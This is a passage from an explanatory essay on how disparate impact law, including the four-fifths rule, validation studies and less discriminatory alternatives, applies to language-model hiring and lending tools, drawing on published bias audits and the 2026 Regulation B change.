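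The ratio therefore describes a particular deployment. A developer could publish the gap of 0.2 for a stated task, prompt and set of test applicants, and customers could use it with their own cut-offs to estimate their ratios. But the gap also depends on who applies. If another hotel's adverts attract Black applicants with more experience, the same model with the same instructions might show no gap.

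Adding randomness to the scores improves the ratio by making the scores less informative about every applicant. Suppose the chain makes the scores random enough that chance adds as much spread as the applicants' own differences do. Measured against this wider spread, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14 standard deviations, and a cut-off that admits 5% of white applicants gives a ratio of 0.74 instead of 0.65.

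### Sample size and significance

Suppose 400 white and 400 Black people apply. With the lower cut-off, 200 white and 168 Black applicants get interviews. With the higher one, 20 and 13 do. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model selected both groups at the same underlying rate. That would happen about 2% of the time for 200 against 168, and about 21% for 20 against 13.

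By the usual 5% standard, the ratio that passes the four-fifths rule is statistically significant, but the 0.65 that fails is not. The chain would need about 1,000 applicants in each group for the 0.65 to be significant. Running the model ten times on the same 400 people would not help, because it would measure the model's randomness more precisely without adding applicants.

Very small groups can make the ratio almost meaningless. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) gives an example loosely based on the New Haven firefighters' case. An employer promotes nobody from either of two groups, one of six people and one of 18. Briscoe and Gebremedhin treat the ratio as 1 because both groups fared equally. If each group then gains one qualified person who is promoted, the rates become one in seven and one in 19, and the ratio jumps to 2.71 (or 0.37, if the higher rate goes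 on the bottom, as in the Guidelines).

AI screening often has the opposite problem, because a large vendor may process millions of applications. With 500,000 people in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.7% would be statistically significant, yet the impact ratio would be 0.994. If significance tests were the only standard, almost any tool used on that scale would fail. Under the Guidelines, practical significance also matters, which is sensible here, and the size of the ratio is useful evidence of it.

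Briscoe and Gebremedhin also object that the ratio ignores qualifications. They propose measuring how far the test over-selects or under-selects each group, by subtracting the share of people it wrongly rejected from the share it wrongly accepted, and then taking the difference between the groups. This measure is closer to the full legal question, but it requires knowing who deserved the job. Employers seldom know that about people they rejected, and a model's developer knows even less.

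### Treating the rule as the law

Software for testing models often leaves out these complications. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists turned a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies into a formula, named the formula "disparate impact", and built it into widely used testing software. They call this "epistemic trespassing", which means experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence.

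The formula also misstates the rule. It divides the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes by the majority group's rate, whereas the Guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60% of a minority group and 40% of the majority, the formula gives 1.5, which indicates no problem. Under the Guidelines, the ratio is 0.67, with the majority group at a disadvantage.

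The result also depends on which outcome the programmer counts. In the hotel example with the higher cut-off, the model rejects 95% of white applicants and 96.75% of Black applicants. Dividing the white rejection rate by the Black rejection rate gives 0.98, which appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the ratio of interview rates is 0.65.

Watkins and colleagues mainly object that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Even choosing the comparison population can be difficult. For firefighters who serve Brooklyn, it might be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues also report that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule.

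The testing software can give users false confidence. One toolkit, Aequitas, described an audit as passing if a group's figure lay between 80% and 125% of the reference group's, and it applied this range to error rates as well as selection rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn, by design, suggested no threshold. One data scientist who couldn't find a threshold there took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

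Their point about liability is right, and it applies more strongly to a language model, where the programmer may also have invented the favourable outcome. But they go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. An impact ratio calculated from the right pool and outcome can be part of the evidence, and New York City requires some employers to calculate one.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent yearly audit of automated hiring tools, with published impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that produce scores, the city's 2023 rules base the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. If the hotel chain has equal numbers of white and Black applicants, this method gives about 0.85, whatever cut-off the chain uses. The chain could publish that ratio, which is above four-fifths, while interviewing only the top few per cent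 of applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.65. A standard cut-off makes tools easier to compare, but the resulting ratio doesn't measure who was actually interviewed.

### Why a name-swap test measures something else

In a name-swap test, researchers give a model the same application under different names and check whether the answer changes. The best-known use of this method is a 2003 field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under stereotypically white and Black names. Researchers like this design because it is inexpensive and shows cause and effect. If only the name changes, the name must explain any consistent difference in the answers.

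But a model can ignore names and still have a large disparate impact. Suppose an employer tells a model to recommend only people with no gap of more than six months in their work history. Of 100 white applicants, 60 meet the rule, and of 100 Black applicants, 42 do. If a tester swaps every name, none of the 200 decisions changes, because the rule depends only on work history. The name-swap test finds no bias, but the impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

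Disparate impact law exists largely for rules of this kind. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed a name-swap test perfectly.

The two measures can also disagree the other way. Suppose a model treats applicants with Black-sounding names less favorably, and three in every hundred of them lose an interview because of it. If the selection rates would otherwise both have been 50%, they become 50% and 47%. The ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, so the rule wouldn't flag the lost interviews. This looks more like disparate treatment, although intent would be hard to prove if the employer didn't know the names affected the output.

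Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, gives some evidence from real data of how much disparity can remain once a system stops responding to group membership. He trained a simple classifier on US census records and used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing in a hiring process. The impact ratio was 0.078 for women and 0.386 for non-white people. He then reset each person's sex, race and age group to the favoured category, ran the classifier again, and corrected every decision that changed. The ratios rose to 0.449 and 0.582, still well below 0.8, because education and working hours also differed between groups. A similar correction to a criminal risk classifier raised its ratio for Black defendants only from 0.645 to 0.703.

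These were not language models, and income is a poor measure of merit, so the numbers don't apply to hiring by chatbot. The mechanism still applies, because a language model that reads a résumé also sees education and work history.

Names are also an imprecise signal of race. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the Hispanic names in their study, one model rated the people as born abroad in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%. A difference in how a model treats "Diego Hernandez" may therefore reflect assumptions about immigration or social class as well as ethnicity. This may not matter much to a plaintiff, since national origin is also protected, but it makes it harder to establish what the model is responding to.

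### Experiments closest to legal evidence

Evidence of disparate impact requires a realistic pool, whose members differ in qualifications, and an outcome that some of them receive. The three experiments that come closest each lack at least one of these.

Morla and colleagues recorded models' decisions, but they had no pool of real applicants. They gave four models fictional profiles and asked for decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name: white, Black or Hispanic, and male or female. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or to imagine a panel discussion. They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 and reported results for 34 combinations of model, subject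 and instructions.

The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of the 34, at 0.774. In that case, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of job applicants with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. With 24 profiles run twice each, those rates are 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48. One more acceptance for the white male names would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

White male names also scored lowest in all four combinations where a statistical test found a consistent difference between groups. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In another hiring combination, Black male names scored lowest and the gap was 4.5 points, but the difference narrowly missed significance. The study could reliably detect large effects but not moderate ones, so the other results don't rule out a moderate bias.

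An earlier draft of the study reported much stronger evidence of bias because of a statistical mistake. It compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of an identical request. Six random numbers usually spread out more than two, so even if names had no effect, the first figure would be about 2.25 times the second on average. The draft's headline result was a ratio of about 2.4. The four-fifths rule has a similar weakness when an employer compares many groups, because the gap between the best and worst of six groups will look larger by chance than the gap between two.

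Because the six applicants in each set have identical qualifications, the 0.774 measures the effect of swapping names, expressed as an impact ratio. It would not reveal a harmful work-history rule. Morla and colleagues accept this limit and describe their benchmark as a screen to use before deployment, not a compliance audit. A court might accept their method as evidence that names influenced a particular employer's tool, but it would need other evidence of how the tool affected that employer's applicants.

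Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used a more realistic applicant pool but did not select anyone from it. They built 60,884 fictional résumés for five occupations from US census and survey data, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then had models score each résumé from 0 to 100 for the relevant job. Some models received the text, and others received an image of the résumé, with or without a photo of the applicant. Most of the models dated from 2024 or earlier. Yu and colleagues analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and protected trait.

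They split the effect of sex or race on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and home state. For sex, for example, the estimate of the second part is how much women's scores would change if they had the education and experience of comparable men but kept their own names and home states.

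The split can reveal bias that an overall comparison hides. In six of the 120 combinations, significant direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have found nothing wrong. The whole disparity came through qualifications in another six combinations and through the proxies in six more. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 combinations. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons.

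The legal labels that Yu and colleagues attach to these parts are too simple. They treat a disparity that comes through education as potentially defensible and one that comes through names or addresses as impermissible. But Duke Power relied on an education requirement and lost because it couldn't connect a diploma to the work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the right categories vary with the job and the law.

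The direct effect is also hard to interpret. It appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé contained no photo and did not state the applicant's sex or race. The models must have responded to something else in the résumé, and Yu and colleagues suggest that they inferred sex or race from details such as names. If so, part of the "direct" effect may be a proxy effect that the statistical method missed because it had to group rare categories together.

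The total effect is more useful than a name swap as a plaintiff's opening evidence because it includes differences in qualifications. It is still not an impact ratio, because the résumés represent people already employed in an occupation, who may differ from a particular company's applicants, and the study sets no cut-off. An employer's own applicants and interview decisions would supply the relevant pool and a cut-off.

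Zollo and colleagues studied the case where a model only summarises résumés and a recruiter makes the choice. They generated 250 fictional résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, one each with a stereotypically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Five small models summarised the résumés, and the researchers first scored each summary with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference version. Average scores for the four groups differed by no more than 0.02 for any model, and Llama 2 had the highest average. A company relying on this test would have chosen Llama 2 and reported that it treated the four groups equally.

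Another language model, in the role of hiring manager, then used the summaries to select candidates for interviews. With summaries by Llama 2, it selected white candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates, even though the underlying résumés were identical. With summaries by Gemma 2, the largest gap between groups was under two percentage points.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers had Llama 2 summarise the résumés without names and added the names only when the simulated manager read the summaries. The bias fell sharply, so most of it had probably come from the summaries.

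In one pair of summaries, the one for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733. The Hernandez summary scored higher on ROUGE, but its tone was less positive and it gave less sign of emotional intelligence. Only Harris got the interview. Measures of length, tone and job-related words distinguished fairer models from less fair ones much better than ROUGE did.

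This experiment produces selection rates, so it looks more like legal evidence than a comparison of wording would. But it is still a name-swap test, with identical qualifications in every group, and the recruiter is simulated. Even the five-point gap might pass the four-fifths rule. Rates of 50% and 45% would give a ratio of 0.90, while 15% and 10% would give 0.67. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, because an employer could repeat it with its current model and its own recruiters. (The section on fair lending covers related experiments with mortgage applications and customer complaints.)

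### Experiments with no selection to count

The other three studies by Zollo and colleagues used models from the same period and measured offensive or sexualised output. Nobody in them receives or loses a job, loan or home, so they aren't evidence of disparate impact in the legal sense. But they show that a change in test conditions can easily reverse a conclusion about bias, which is a problem for any test, including one that measures selection decisions.

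The first of these concerned red-teaming. Testers often use one language model to write hostile questions for another, so Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 question templates each. They put the questions to four chatbots, with women as the target group, and counted toxic answers. Across all seven sets of questions, Llama 3 8B was clearly the worst of the four. But on the questions written by Mistral 7B, Llama appeared to be the best. A developer who used only Mistral's questions could have released the worst model and reported that it was the fairest.

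Another study tested whether results from a single question carry over to a conversation. The researchers asked several chatbots hostile questions about gay people, either alone or after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. The smaller of two Gemma 2 models seemed more biased than the larger one when the questions were asked alone, but the larger one was consistently more biased after earlier exchanges. This matters for hiring assistants because a recruiter may discuss several candidates in one long chat, while a tester normally starts a new chat each time.

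The last study tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers asked for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women and changed only the guidance scale, which users can adjust. An automatic classifier rated how sexualised each picture was. At a setting of 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher, while the other groups' scores barely changed. A developer who tested only the lowest setting would have missed this disparity, and a user could produce it without retraining the model.

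Zollo and colleagues warn that flexible tests like these are open to "discrimination hacking", in which a company chooses, deliberately or not, a test that makes its system look fair. An employer can do the same with an impact ratio by testing at a generous cut-off. The simplest protection is for the employer to test with the prompt, settings, pool and cut-off it will actually use, and to write them down before looking at the results.

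In 2024, OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT answers users differently because of their names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the study as research on "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. Screening job applicants instead raises questions of fairness to a third person, whom an institution is judging.

"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request under different user names. There were too many pairs of answers for people to read, so the researchers used another language model to look for patterns. Overall quality did not differ between groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences that names produced reflected a harmful stereotype. But when asked for simple "ECE" projects, an older model took the letters to mean early childhood education for a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering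 for one with a man's.

This study is the least like legal evidence of impact. It has no applicant pool, and its outputs, such as a list of projects for toddlers, don't deny anyone a job. Like other name-swap tests, it can't detect advice that serves one group worse for reasons unconnected to names. But it measures something the developer controls and can test without knowing how customers will use the model. OpenAI has kept running such tests, and *GPT-5.6*, its 2026 safety report for that model, includes a first-person fairness evaluation. A rejected applicant could cite a bad result on that evaluation as a reason to investigate an employer's tool, but would still need the employer's records to calculate a ratio.

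## What would business necessity mean for a model with no fixed purpose?

An employer has to prove business necessity for a particular use of a language model, because the defence concerns a specific job. Suppose the hotel chain's rejected applicants get its records and calculate an impact ratio of 0.65. To win under Title VII, the chain would still have to prove that the way it uses the model to choose front-desk managers is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The developer may have shown that the model can pass law exams and write software, but that isn't evidence that it can identify who will run a front desk well.

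### How an employer validates a test

The established way to prove job-relatedness is a validity study under the Uniform Guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would remain even if the EEOC withdraws its version of the guidelines, so employers would still need a way to defend their tests.

A criterion-related study checks whether scores predict performance. The hotel chain would first analyse the job and choose a measure of doing it well, such as billing errors or guests' ratings. It would then have the model score applicants, hire some of them without looking at the scores, and compare scores with performance a year later. A quicker version uses managers the chain already employs. Under the Guidelines, the relationship generally has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. On a scale where 0 means no relationship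 and 1 a perfect one, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough with 300 managers. With 30 managers it takes about 0.36, so a small chain may fail to validate a tool that works.

If the chain has hired only applicants who scored above 70, its managers' scores will be close together, which usually makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Statisticians can adjust for this, which usually helps the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, lists a description of such adjustments among the documentation requirements that it calls incomprehensible to a typical employer.

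A content study needs a representative sample of the work, so the hotel chain could give applicants an angry email from a guest whose room it had double-booked and have the model grade their replies. Front-desk managers answer such emails, so the exercise has a good claim to content validity, provided experienced managers would grade the replies much as the model does. Under the Guidelines, a content study alone can't support a measure of a general trait such as intelligence, judgement or leadership, so this method doesn't suit a prompt that asks the model to rate "leadership potential" from a résumé.

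If the model rates applicants on a trait such as conscientiousness, the chain would need a construct study showing that the rating measures that trait and that conscientious people make better front-desk managers. The first is hard to show, because a friend or another language model may have written an applicant's careful covering letter. The Guidelines describe construct validation as an arduous effort that takes a series of studies, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 25 "essential" documentation items for it, compared with 19 for a content study.

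Each of these studies needs a specific job to supply the performance measure, the sample of work or the reason a trait matters. The Supreme Court considered a general test used for many jobs in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill used the Wonderlic, the intelligence test from *Griggs*, along with another test. Four months before trial, it hired an expert to validate them. The scores correlated with supervisors' ratings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The Court refused to accept these mixed results as support for the whole testing programme. It held that an employer may apply results from a job it has studied to one it hasn't only if there are no significant differences between the jobs.

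### Model, prompt or process?

The hotel chain might try to validate the model alone, the model with its prompt, or the whole hiring process.

The model alone doesn't score front-desk managers, so the developer has no scores to compare with their performance. The developer can report the model's results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But a model could do accounting tasks well and still be poor at predicting who will be a good accountant.

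A model combined with a prompt is something like a test. If the prompt is "Score this application from 0 to 100 for the front-desk manager's job, using these five criteria," the chain can run a validation study on the scores. The results hold only for that model and prompt. If the developer replaces the model in March, or a recruiter adds "we want high-energy people" to the prompt, the chain has a new test. It could re-score a sample of old applications after each change. If the new scores rank people in nearly the same order, the old study is still good evidence. Otherwise, the chain should validate again.

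A study of the whole process comes closest to what applicants experience, because it includes the cut-off and the recruiter. But it can hide a useless component. Suppose recruiters interview the 60 applicants with the highest scores, choose well among them, and the new managers perform well. The recruiters might have found equally good managers among 60 applicants picked at random. The Office of Legal Counsel observes that an employer can't justify a practice until the plaintiff has identified it, so the plaintiff's choice largely determines what the employer has to validate. If the plaintiff challenges the scoring, the quality of the final hires is a weak defense.

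Validation therefore makes the most sense for a configuration, meaning a version of the model with a prompt, settings and a cut-off, used for one job.

### Is general usefulness enough?

An employer might object that validating a model for each use is too much to ask when the model is valued for doing many things well. A company buys one model for recruiting, payroll and customer letters, and nobody expects it to validate a word processor for each of those tasks. Cen and colleagues describe a hypothetical employer that screens application packages with language and video models. The employer argues that the tool reduces screening time while finding candidates who suit each job.

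Saving time is a real business need, but it justifies only having some quick way to screen people, and a lottery would be quicker than the ranking. Because the ranking produced the disparity, the chain has to show that the ranking helps it find good managers. This is the second half of the invented employer's defence, and it requires evidence about each job, since the answer to Burrows's question about any screening device can be yes for hotel managers and no for welders. The Guidelines also bar employers from using the general reputation of a test or its publisher in place of evidence.

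*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that a model's accuracy and disparate impact both depend on the data, so nobody can determine either in the abstract. A claim that a model is "90% accurate at screening" means nothing until someone specifies the applicants and what counts as a correct decision.

General usefulness is a better defence for tasks that hardly vary between jobs. An employer that uses a model to transcribe interviews needs an accurate transcript whether the applicant wants to be a nurse or a welder. A developer could test transcription once, across many accents, and its customers could reasonably rely on much of the result. The defence would also be stronger if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's low standard for business necessity, although the employer would still have to defend a particular practice for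 a particular position.

### Equal accuracy, unequal impact

Even if the hotel chain validates its scores, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Research on model multiplicity suggests that such alternatives are often available. Multiplicity means that many models can be equally accurate at a task and still treat individuals and groups differently. If two models each misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants, with no overlap, both are 80% accurate but they disagree about 400 applicants. One may advance far more Black applicants than the other.

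*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible model's. A model picked at random from this set was much less fair than the fairest one, both in theory and on three datasets. A company that trains only for accuracy is therefore unlikely to get the fairest of these models.

The set also grows very quickly with the tolerance. In a simplified example with 100 applicants, there are 100 ways to change one decision, 4,950 ways to change two and about 75 million ways to change five. Tolerating up to five changes allows about 79 million lists of decisions, and 95% of them change exactly five. Dai and colleagues prove something similar for large datasets, where the average model in the set uses up the whole tolerance. They advise companies to search with the largest loss of accuracy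 their business can accept, and to be ready for the full loss. But their set contains every possible pattern of decisions within the tolerance, and training may never produce some of them.

### How to recognise a better model

Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative qualifies if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They require a projection because measured results are too easy to manipulate. A plaintiff could propose a rule that selects exactly the people in the company's old records who turned out well, plus everyone who applied after launch. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap among the new applicants, but no employer could use it.

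Less absurd models can have the same fault, since a large neural network can memorise the data it learned from. Engineers normally guard against this by testing the model on data held back from training. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no such data when it evaluates a proposed alternative, so it has to judge what is reasonable. For example, it should be more sceptical if the plaintiff proposes replacing a simple formula with a very complex model.

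Laufer and colleagues also identify a problem of timing. Suppose a company finds two models equally good before launch and picks one. A year later, it learns from the records of real applicants that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think data from before launch are the fairer basis for judging what the company did, while all the data are better for deciding what it should do next. They leave this conflict for courts to resolve.

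A defendant may argue that its accuracy makes the disparity unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues show when this is true. They measure a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

TPR is the share of suitable people it selects, FPR is the share of unsuitable people it selects, and λ is how much the employer minds the second kind of result. A selection rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the model's utility is no higher than

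U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of groups 1 and 2, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the proportions of each group that are suitable. Group 1 has the higher proportion.

Suppose each group has 500 people, of whom 300 are suitable in group 1 and 200 in group 2. With λ equal to 1, U* is 0.8, which here corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Perfect decisions would select 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. Rejecting 100 suitable people from group 1 would make both rates 40%, with 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. So an employer whose model is 80% accurate can't claim that an equally accurate alternative with equal selection rates is mathematically impossible.

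But the rule in this example requires knowing in advance who is suitable, and it treats the groups differently; a later section discusses whether that would be lawful. Laufer and colleagues caution that a rule can exist in theory even if no reasonable model can achieve it. The theorem rules out one defence, but the plaintiff still has to find an alternative.

Companies may also object that searching for a less discriminatory model is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. However, Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about its applicants can efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one, which is enough if the law disregards trivial improvements. Real companies have only samples of data, so the proof doesn't show that their own searches will succeed.

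Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search on two standard datasets. They trained thousands of similar models by resampling the training records or changing a random starting value. They chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates from up to 100 of these, then tested it on fresh data. The gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points on US census records, where the models predicted who earned more than $50,000. Two of the four searches on these records also raised utility, while one lowered it significantly. No search significantly reduced the gap on a much smaller set of German credit records, where it was tiny to begin with.

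Even the successful searches often missed the fairest of the 100 models. The chosen model was the fairest on fresh data in 0.4% to 73% of trials, depending on the dataset and method. A company that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a fairer model, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing it for that. This seems right, since a company that fears its test records could be used against it has a reason not to search at all.

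### Proving that an alternative exists without building it

Few plaintiffs can train a rival model. In an example by Cen and colleagues, the plaintiff first lacks the computing power and then the data. The employer refuses to share its training data, and then refuses access to its model, on the grounds that each is a trade secret, and the judge agrees both times. Cen and colleagues propose that the plaintiff prove that a better model exists instead of training one.

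For each size of gap between groups, there is a lowest error that a model of a given size can achieve. The line through these best points is called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is far from the line, the employer could have had a smaller gap with no more error. Tracing the line normally means training many models as large as the disputed one, but Cen and colleagues derive a formula that avoids this. In outline:

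lowest error at a given gap ≤ B + a curve that depends on the gap

The shape of the curve depends on the task. B falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, so the plaintiff can train some small models, perhaps as few as seven, fit the formula to their results, and calculate where the line should be for a large one.

The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data it was trained on. Suppose the employer's model has a gap of 12 percentage points, and the estimated line reaches the same error at a gap of five. The seven-point difference indicates how easily the employer could have found a model with the same error and a smaller gap.

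The experiments so far use only synthetic data. The mathematics assumes that group membership changes everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor, and that the information in applications is unrelated to group membership. The second assumption is false for résumés, but Cen and colleagues expect this to matter little for the best models, and the formula still worked in simulations that violated their assumptions. They say they can't predict whether courts will accept such an estimate as proof. If courts don't, the estimate might still persuade a judge to order the employer to share data.

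The method works better for a classifier trained on past applicants than for the hotel chain's chatbot. The chatbot learned from a vast amount of text, hardly any of which records who became a good front-desk manager. A small sample of that text would help the plaintiff very little, and the model's size is a poor guide to how well it could do this one task. If a vendor had fine-tuned a model on hiring records, the plaintiff could request a sample of those records, and the estimate would be more useful.

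### Alternatives the hotel chain could adopt

With a general-purpose model, the plaintiff can often propose a change that requires no training, most simply a different prompt. If the chain prompts the model to assess "polish" and "cultural fit", the plaintiff's expert can replace these criteria with experience of booking systems and handling complaints, then score the same applications again. The expert can also try the original prompt on a rival developer's model. Cen and colleagues mention a competing product as one way for a plaintiff to avoid training a model, and competing language models are easy to find.

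A lower cut-off will usually raise the impact ratio, but it means more interviews. The chain could avoid the extra interviews by drawing lots among everyone above the lower cut-off, though it would lose some accuracy. Fine-tuning on the chain's own records might improve both accuracy and the ratio, but it costs more and could teach the model whatever biases affected past hiring.

An alternative also need not be a predictive model, as Laufer and colleagues point out. The chain's recruiters could read the applications themselves, or every applicant could answer the angry email. A court would have to compare the cost and results of these alternatives with those of the chain's present method, and human recruiters might have a worse ratio than the model.

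When alternatives are easy to test, an expert is more likely to find one that only appears to work. An expert who tries 200 prompts on last year's applicants will probably find one that does well by luck, and a prompt could even list the applicants to approve. A judge could reduce this risk by withholding half of the applications until each side's expert had settled on a configuration. If a prompt performed equally well on the withheld half, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

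### Three configurations and two readings of "equally effective"

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply to the hotel chain, and trained assessors later find that 340 of the 1,000 are suitable. The chain's current configuration, A, advances 340 people. The plaintiff's expert tests two other configurations, B and C, that advance the same number at the same cost. B has a prompt with more specific criteria. C uses that prompt and also hides gaps in applicants' work histories.

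| Configuration | Accuracy | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 80% | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| B | 80% | 187 | 153 | 0.82 |
| C | 78% | 179 | 161 | 0.90 |

Under A or B, 240 of the 340 people who advance are suitable. Under C, 230 are.

On a strict reading of "equally effective", an alternative must be at least as accurate as the current practice and no more expensive or burdensome. B qualifies but C does not, because C loses ten suitable people. On a lenient reading, an alternative only has to meet the chain's legitimate need about as well, so both qualify. Compared with A, 13 more Black applicants would advance under B and 21 more under C.

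The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strict view because it holds that disparate impact law exists to detect hidden intent. If an employer refuses an alternative that has no disadvantages, one may suspect that it wants the disparity. If the alternative is less accurate or costs more, the employer has an innocent reason to refuse it, so on this theory rejecting C is not suspicious.

But if the law exists to remove unnecessary barriers, whatever the motive, the lenient reading makes more sense. Older authority also supports it, in language that doesn't require an alternative to work exactly as well as the existing procedure. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court described an alternative as one that "would also serve" the employer's legitimate interest, and the Guidelines refer to procedures that are "substantially equally valid".

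An exact tie would be hard to prove anyway. With 1,000 applicants, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points. Comparing the configurations on the same people reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The plaintiff could argue that nobody has proved C is worse. But the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so uncertainty favours the chain, which could argue that nobody has proved B is as good as A. If a court also followed the Office's view that the employer wins whenever effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", even B might fail.

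The lenient reading needs a limit. If the chain adopts C, another plaintiff could propose a configuration with 76% accuracy, and a third could propose one with 74%. Dai and colleagues' result suggests this is a realistic worry, because a search that permits some loss of accuracy tends to use the full amount permitted. A court could base the limit on the employer's own behaviour. If the chain chose a cheaper model that it knew was three points less accurate than the best one on sale, it can't convincingly call two points essential. The last two points probably do matter to the chain if it paid a great deal for them.

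The answer also depends on which option the chain already uses. If it uses B, the ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 187 and 153 only about 2% of the time, so a plaintiff might still get past the first step. The plaintiff could then offer only C as an alternative, and only on the lenient reading. If the chain already uses C, neither A nor B helps the plaintiff on either reading.

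### Can a developer search across uses it does not know?

The developer of a general-purpose model can't search for a less discriminatory alternative as Laufer and colleagues define one. Their results assume a fixed dataset and a fixed outcome to predict, and the developer has neither. Suppose it has two candidate versions of its next model, equally capable in general. With one typical prompt, the first version has an impact ratio of 0.85 for hotel managers and 0.72 for nurses, and the second has the reverse. Neither version is less discriminatory overall. Somebody could later find a job for which the unreleased version would have been better, so if that were enough for liability, the developer would be liable whichever version it released.

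Developers can foresee some uses, though, even if no customer has announced them. They know, for example, that recruiters give résumés to chat assistants. Before release, a developer could pick twenty common jobs, write ordinary prompts for each, and test every version it is considering on the same realistic applications. If two versions are otherwise equal, a smaller gap between groups for nearly all twenty jobs is a good reason to choose one over the other. If the results are mixed, the developer could publish them so that a hospital, for example, knows to test the model carefully before using it to screen nurses. These tests fall well short of proving business necessity, because the developer still doesn't know which applicants would do the job well.

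The deployer should be mainly responsible for searching for the best configuration, because it knows the job and can change the prompt quickly, but it can only choose among what developers offer. Developers can help by keeping old versions available long enough for customers to compare them, and by letting outside auditors run the same tests. A developer that sells a recruiting product has less excuse for leaving the search to others, because it knows how the product will be used and can work with customers to collect evidence about performance. The task is more manageable for lenders, since they usually want to predict only whether a borrower will repay, and some already search for fairer models.

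## What does fair lending practice show about compliance?

Since 21 July 2026, the federal regulation on credit discrimination has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. Many lenders still have reason to test their models for it, because federal housing law and some state laws do recognise it. They also know how to do it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes lenders' fair lending programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. Those programmes developed around credit scores, and only some of their methods work on a language model.

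### The 2026 credit rule

The Act makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted that passage in a rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

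In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues mainly from the wording of the credit statute. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable. Both phrases describe consequences, and the credit statute has no similar language. The federal age discrimination statute has one clause with such a phrase and one without, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that only the clause with the phrase covers disparate impact. The bureau also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they write their policies and deters them from using cheaper or newer methods.

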